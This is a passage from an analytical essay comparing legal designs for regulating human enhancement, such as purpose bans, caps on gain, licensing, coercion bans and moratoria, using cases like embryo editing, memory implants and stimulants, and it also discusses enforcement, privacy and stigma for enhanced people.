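| Stimulant for a healthy surgeon | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows if a doctor prescribes it | Allows | Allows |
| Employer's demand that healthy staff get an implant | Forbids | Allows | Depends on the gain | Allows in a licensed clinic | Forbids | Forbids until review |

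### Purpose and technique

A ban by purpose comes closest to what most opponents of enhancement want, but what it prohibits depends on how it defines "illness". The Council of Europe counts prevention as medical, so its definition would allow the heart-disease edit. The scientists and ethicists who proposed a moratorium on heritable editing in 2019 used a narrower definition. As the law professor Kerry Lynn Macintosh points out in *Heritable Genome Editing and the Downsides of a Global Moratorium* (2019), they classed it as enhancement to substitute a natural variant that lowers the risk of disease.

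Some genetic edits may both protect against disease and enhance abilities. Mice with less CCR5 activity learn better, so a CCR5 edit meant to protect a child from HIV might also affect memory. Macintosh thinks a law that forbids enhancement could therefore block protective edits.

After a night without sleep, a surgeon might operate more safely with modafinil than without it. The European Parliament study *Human Enhancement* (Coenen, Schuijff and colleagues, 2009) found that such drugs mainly help people who are tired or under stress, a state it described as closer to disease than to well-being. If the law accepts that view, it would have to count every tired worker as a patient. If it rejects that view, the ban may put the surgeon's patients at risk, although the hospital could avoid this by letting the surgeon sleep first.

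A purpose ban also leaves disabled workers open to pressure from employers. It stops an employer from requiring healthy staff to get implants, but medical implants stay legal, so the employer could still tell a driver with epilepsy to accept one or leave.

The technique ban has nearly the opposite faults. It forbids editing an embryo to protect against heart disease but allows embryo selection for intelligence, which is odd if the aim is to prevent designer babies. *Moral reasons to edit the human genome* argues that only particular applications of a technology can be good or bad. It would allow embryo editing unless people could reasonably expect a particular use to cause or worsen social harms, such as social division.

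That test would be very hard to apply, because the social effect of an edit depends on how many families use it, which nobody knows when a regulator considers the first application. A ban on the technique is easier to apply, because an embryologist always knows whether he or she has edited an embryo. It also suits a legislature that worries mainly about safety, since for now the danger comes from the technique itself.

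### A cap on the gain

A cap on the size of the enhancement would allow modest gains and ban dramatic ones. A surgeon's use of methylphenidate would fall well within the cap, since the drug's average benefit is equivalent to about three IQ points. Choosing among five embryos would also be allowed, since the expected gain is about four points.

The memory implant is harder to check, because an official would have to test each user before and after surgery, and scores vary by chance. Suppose each score has a typical error of 3 points. The difference between the two scores would then have a typical error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. A user who really gained 10 points would have about a 28% chance of appearing to be under the limit of 7.5. About 4% of people who gained nothing would appear to exceed it, and that share would rise to about 20% if practice raised everyone's second score by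 4 points.

Users could also cheat by deliberately answering badly on the second test. Athletes can't cheat a testosterone blood test this way, because the result doesn't depend on how hard they try.

A regulator could avoid much of this by capping the average gain that a product shows in a trial. But people could then combine products. If their effects added up, four legal gains of five points would make an illegal gain of 20. Embryos have no earlier score, so the law could cap only the predicted gain. The result for the AI-linked implant depends on whether the user takes the test with the link on.

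The Italian philosopher Roberto Mordacci suggested judging enhancements by whether their effects are harmful rather than how large they are. As Coenen and colleagues describe it, his proposal would permit an enhancement unless it intentionally disfigured the body, intentionally narrowed a person's desires, impaired reasoning, impeded free choice or violated equal dignity. It would allow a great improvement in memory but not the creation of someone whose only desire is to run, a danger that a cap would not prevent. However, Mordacci includes unfairness under equal dignity, so the last condition would reopen the argument about whether rich people should be able to buy an advantage.

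### Licences and coercion

Licensing alone forbids none of the seven cases. It keeps amateurs from performing brain surgery and lets inspectors know which clinics to visit, but a licensed clinic could still sell the memory implant to anyone who could pay. British fertility law avoids this by combining licensing with a second design, a list of the purposes for which clinics may test embryos.

The experts whom Coenen and colleagues consulted thought professional ethics would not fill the gap. They expected some practitioners to satisfy any wish a patient would pay for, and wanted public rules for all practitioners, including those outside the public health system.

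A government would also have to decide whether enhancement is medicine. *Promoting ethics for human enhancement technologies* (2021), from SIENNA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of new technology, calls for an urgent answer because the answer determines which regulations apply. A regulator would want trial evidence before licensing an implant for healthy people. But *Ethical Guidance for Research with a Potential for Human Enhancement* (Erden and Brey, 2021) warns that ethics committees may refuse such trials when the participants face surgical risks without a proven medical benefit. If committees refused, clinics could not get the evidence they needed for a licence, and the licensing law would work as a total ban.

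The ban on coercion forbids only the employer's demand. For people who think adults should control their own bodies, that may be the right result in every case. Marot (2018), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, traces the growth of the idea of such control in European law to a 2002 case in which the European Court of Human Rights recognised personal autonomy. But the case does not make stricter bans unlawful. Diane Pretty, who was terminally ill, wanted an assurance that Britain would not prosecute her husband for helping her die, and she lost. The court let the state limit her choice to protect vulnerable people.

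The main weakness of this design is that people can be pressured without an explicit demand. Coenen and colleagues doubt that a decision is free once enhancement has become a normal part of professional competition. Erden and Brey therefore advise against developing any enhancement for work, education or the army that is irreversible or goes inside the body. This rule could allow a powered exoskeleton that a warehouse worker takes off after a shift, but not a brain implant. It is much stricter than a ban on coercion because it would also deny the implant to a worker who sincerely wanted it.

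A ban on coercion also doesn't protect children, who cannot give informed consent. Erden and Brey would consider enhancing children only after the method had proved safe in adults and gained wide acceptance among them. Embryo selection can never meet that condition, because no adult can undergo it.

### Moratoria and safety tests

A moratorium has to take its scope from another design, so it has the same flaws until it expires, which may take a long time. Macintosh argues that people prefer whatever rule already exists, so legislators find it easier to renew a temporary ban than to end it. Congress's yearly renewals of its budget rider on embryo editing support her argument.

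She also thinks a moratorium would deter investment in basic research. Under the 2019 proposal, a country that wanted to allow a particular edit would first have to notify the world, take part in an international discussion, assess the scientific and moral issues, and decide whether its society broadly agreed. Investors could not predict how long that would take, and a country might never be able to show a consensus.

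But some temporary rules do change, as when the NIH revised its recombinant DNA rules after evidence of safety came in. A moratorium on embryo editing could do the same if it stated which results would end it, such as rates of mosaicism and large DNA deletions below a set maximum in tests by independent laboratories. A fixed period, like the ten years that gene therapy organisations proposed in 2025, gives researchers no such target. Laboratory results can't resolve objections based on fairness or dignity, however, so legislators who hold those objections would be more honest to pass an ordinary ban.

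Macintosh would instead regulate heritable editing only for safety and efficacy, without distinguishing treatment from enhancement. She expects regulators to approve corrections of disease genes first, protective variants later, and enhancements last, if at all, because the biology of enhancement is so complex. Her rule would solve the problem of edits with two effects. If legislators applied it to implants, they would allow a safe memory implant in any office and leave employers free to demand it. Macintosh regards worries about inequality as too speculative to justify blocking a potentially lifesaving technique. That is reasonable for embryo editing today, but pressure to keep up is less speculative, since athletes already face it.

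A combination of rules could avoid several of these errors. For example, a law could ban coercion, restrict brain implants to licensed clinics, require a committee to approve each healthy user, and prohibit pregnancies with edited embryos until stated safety conditions were met. It would stop the employer, leave stimulants to prescription law, and might eventually allow the heart-disease edit in embryos. But it would still permit embryo selection for intelligence. The committee would also need grounds for refusing a memory implant, and UNESCO's Recommendation does not provide them because it leaves governments to sort enhancements.

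### The European proposals

European researchers have mostly proposed institutions and guidance. Coenen and colleagues considered five policies: a total ban on technology that alters "human nature", no common policy, a broadly favourable approach, a broadly restrictive one, and case-by-case decisions. They rejected a total ban because lawmakers would have to define human nature and would outlaw some technologies already in use. They rejected having no common policy because different national rules would increase inequality and encourage people to travel abroad for enhancement. Participants in a workshop at the European Parliament in February 2009 seemed to prefer the case-by-case approach.

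The EU would need common principles for any of the remaining three options, so the study proposed a European body to develop them. This could be a temporary committee of the Parliament, like the one on human genetics in 2000, or a working group of the European Commission. It would monitor research, assess risks, consult the public and help decide how far each country could make its own rules. It would advise on policy but could not ban anything. Twelve years later, SIENNA reported that no policy body at the European level was tracking enhancement, and repeated the call for one.

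Erden and Brey, philosophers at the University of Twente, put SIENNA's ethics guidelines to more direct use by adapting them for researchers who apply to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund. Applicants ask whether their project aims to raise human abilities beyond normal levels, and whether somebody could use its results that way without much further development. If either answer is yes, the guidance recommends that they assess the ethical issues, plan how to reduce them, and update the plan as the work proceeds.

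The second question can help identify a product like the dementia implant years before anyone sells it. One of Erden and Brey's examples is a cochlear implant for deaf people that, with the right settings, would also let them hear sounds beyond the normal human range.

The guidance bars some projects unless researchers redesign them, including those that would damage healthy tissue without medical need. It puts genetic enhancement in the same group, saying that the Oviedo Convention makes it illegal. That overstates the law, because the treaty binds only countries that have ratified it, and Germany has not. The guidance is also only a funding rule, so a company with private investors can ignore it.

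### Where a regulator can act

The roughly 450 IVF clinics and few thousand neurosurgeons in the United States are much easier to supervise than the millions of people with stimulant prescriptions. A surgeon who operates illegally can lose their career, and needs an operating theatre and a team whose members might report the operation.

It may be best to regulate device makers, because an implant depends on their software. A regulator could order the maker of a cochlear implant like the one Erden and Brey describe to lock the settings for sounds beyond the human range. Some users would probably break the lock. People with diabetes reprogrammed their insulin pumps to adjust doses automatically before any company sold a system that did so.

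No regulator can prevent accidental discoveries, as Coenen and colleagues note. In 2008 surgeons in Toronto reported that stimulating a man's brain to reduce his appetite had unexpectedly brought back vivid memories. His scores on some memory tests also improved. Later trials of similar stimulation in Alzheimer's patients were disappointing, but a future accident might lead to something that works better. A law can only govern what happens after such a discovery, such as whether the surgeon may offer the same stimulation to other people.

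The experts in the 2009 study also suggested registering some procedures, such as deep brain stimulation, so that doctors could learn from one another's results. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* (Liu, 2020) calls for a better global registry of genome editing research and binding mechanisms between countries. However, a registry mostly records people who are willing to register. For example, He Jiankui entered his trial in China's registry only after the twins were born.

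### Treatment abroad

Macintosh expects some parents to go abroad for edited embryos, as others already do for fertility treatments that are illegal at home. A government could punish them when they return. In 2024, for example, Italy made it a crime for its citizens to use a surrogate in another country, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. But the evidence is usually abroad, and a prison sentence would separate a young child from a parent.

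Implants give the authorities more opportunities to enforce a ban than edited embryos do, because a person with an implant needs repairs and software updates for years, while a family that returns from abroad with an edited child needs nothing more from the clinic. A government could forbid domestic companies to provide this maintenance. Refusing medical care would be much harder to defend, since hospitals treat people who have injured themselves with illegal drugs.

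Open borders make the problem worse within the EU. Coenen and colleagues warned that national health systems would come under pressure to allow whatever their neighbours allowed. A 2011 EU directive limits that pressure, because a country generally has to reimburse treatment abroad only if it would have covered it at home. Patients can still go abroad for treatment their own country doesn't cover if they pay for it themselves.

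### What inspection would cost in privacy

To enforce a ban against users, officials would need evidence from their bodies. A scan may not show why somebody has an implant, so officials might also want the implant's records, which could include its settings, hours of use and the brain activity it measured. Officials who read these records could learn far more about the user than whether he or she had broken the law.

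Edited genes are harder to find. *The Ethics of Protecting 'CRISPR Babies'* (2022), from the Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice, describes a meeting where the geneticist Helen O'Neill said that scientists can already tell CRISPR mutations from natural ones with a saliva sample. Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist, added that one sample could mislead if the person's cells carry different edits. O'Neill's claim is plausible for irregular cuts like those in He Jiankui's twins, but it is unlikely to hold for a precise edit that copies a common natural variant, because the edited stretch of DNA would match that of many other people.

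Officials could detect such an edit by testing the parents as well. Any particular DNA letter changes spontaneously in roughly one birth in 100 million, so a variant that neither parent carries would be strong evidence. But if a country tested 600,000 babies a year for 1,000 variants, chance alone would flag about six innocent families:

600,000 × 1,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 6

A mismatch between a child's genes and the parents' would far more often mean that the child came from a donor's egg or sperm, or had a different father, which the family might not want the state to know. Embryo selection would leave no trace, because the child has an ordinary mixture of the parents' genes.

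Compulsory testing would also be hard to reconcile with existing privacy law. Marot explains that a 2008 American law forbids employers and health insurers from requesting genetic information, and that EU law treats it as sensitive data. One person's results also reveal information about their relatives.

Inspecting clinics' records and punishing only providers, as American law does with growth hormone, would be less intrusive than routinely searching people's brains and genes. Some users would escape the ban by going abroad or getting pills from friends, but for most kinds of augmentation that seems better than routine searches.

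### People who are already enhanced

A ban might come after some people had bought implants. Forcing them to have the devices removed would mean brain surgery without consent. Removal can also be traumatic. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her of seizures. When its maker ran out of money, she tried to buy the device but had to give it up, and she felt she had lost part of herself.

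A fair law would therefore let existing users keep their implants and let companies maintain them. It could still forbid upgrades that increased the enhancement. Erden and Brey ask developers to consider in advance who will own software and hardware that could become inseparable from the user.

Genetic edits can't be removed from a child, and Macintosh argues that bans on heritable editing would harm the edited children who were born anyway. She says a law intended to prevent a certain kind of person from existing marks such people as unworthy. Legislators can make this worse if they justify the ban by saying that enhanced children would have unfair advantages, because this describes the children as superior and unjust. Neighbours might then suspect even a child with one corrected disease gene of having secret enhancements.

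One could object that children born through IVF face no such stigma. Macintosh replies that IVF is legal in the United States, does not alter genes, and has never made people fear superior competitors. One could also object that laws against rape do not insult children conceived through rape. She answers that those laws exist because of what the attacker did to the victim, whereas a ban based on inequality treats the child's traits as the problem.

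French law provides some evidence for her side. France banned surrogacy and for years refused to recognise the legal link between children born to surrogates abroad and the parents who had arranged the births. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this violated the children's right to respect for their private life. The ruling did not require France to legalise surrogacy, so a country can limit the harm of a ban by forbidding the procedure without penalising the child.

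Macintosh's argument is much weaker against a ban based on safety. Manufacturers withdrew thalidomide because it injured babies in the womb, and withdrawing it did not imply that the survivors should not exist. Macintosh objects that Congress went further than safety required when it stopped the FDA from considering applications, and that this implied edited children would be defective. But her own system would also forbid transferring an edited embryo until regulators considered it safe. A child born in breach of that rule would be in much the same position as one born in breach of a moratorium.

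How much stigma edited children would face is also unknown. The identities of the three children He Jiankui edited are secret. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, received almost entirely positive coverage in Britain when she was born, partly because newspapers presented her parents as an ordinary, respectable family. But IVF was legal, so her case can't be used to test Macintosh's claim about the law. Macintosh had made a similar argument about human clones in an earlier book, *Illegal Beings*. *Book review* (2007), in the *Human Rights Law Review*, called that book original but raised serious questions about whether it could be applied in practice.

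Measures meant to protect children can also single them out. The Chinese bioethicists Qiu Renzong and Lei Ruipeng proposed regular, lifelong genome sequencing for the three children and a research institute to look after their welfare. They also wanted He Jiankui to be financially responsible for them, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Jailed scientist Dr He Jiankui should be made responsible for children*. At the 2022 meeting, the bioethicist Sarah Chan objected that people with natural mutations do not live under surveillance, and that the plan risked causing the discrimination it was meant to prevent. Lei answered that editing might have done serious damage that current tests could not easily find, and that the proposal was only a first draft.

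Most of the panel wanted the children to have the same healthcare as other children, with genetic counselling if they needed it. Ryan Ferrell, a former consultant to He Jiankui, said the families wanted an independent and compassionate medical team. The families had reason to fear even ordinary appointments, partly because of the stigma of HIV in China.

People without augmentations could eventually face discrimination too. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* asks whether insurers might one day charge people more because their genes had not been edited to prevent a disease. A law should therefore protect people both with and without augmentations, as Erden and Brey recommend for research projects. The American law of 2008 does this only in part, because it covers genetic information in employment and health insurance but not in life insurance, and it does not cover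 implants.
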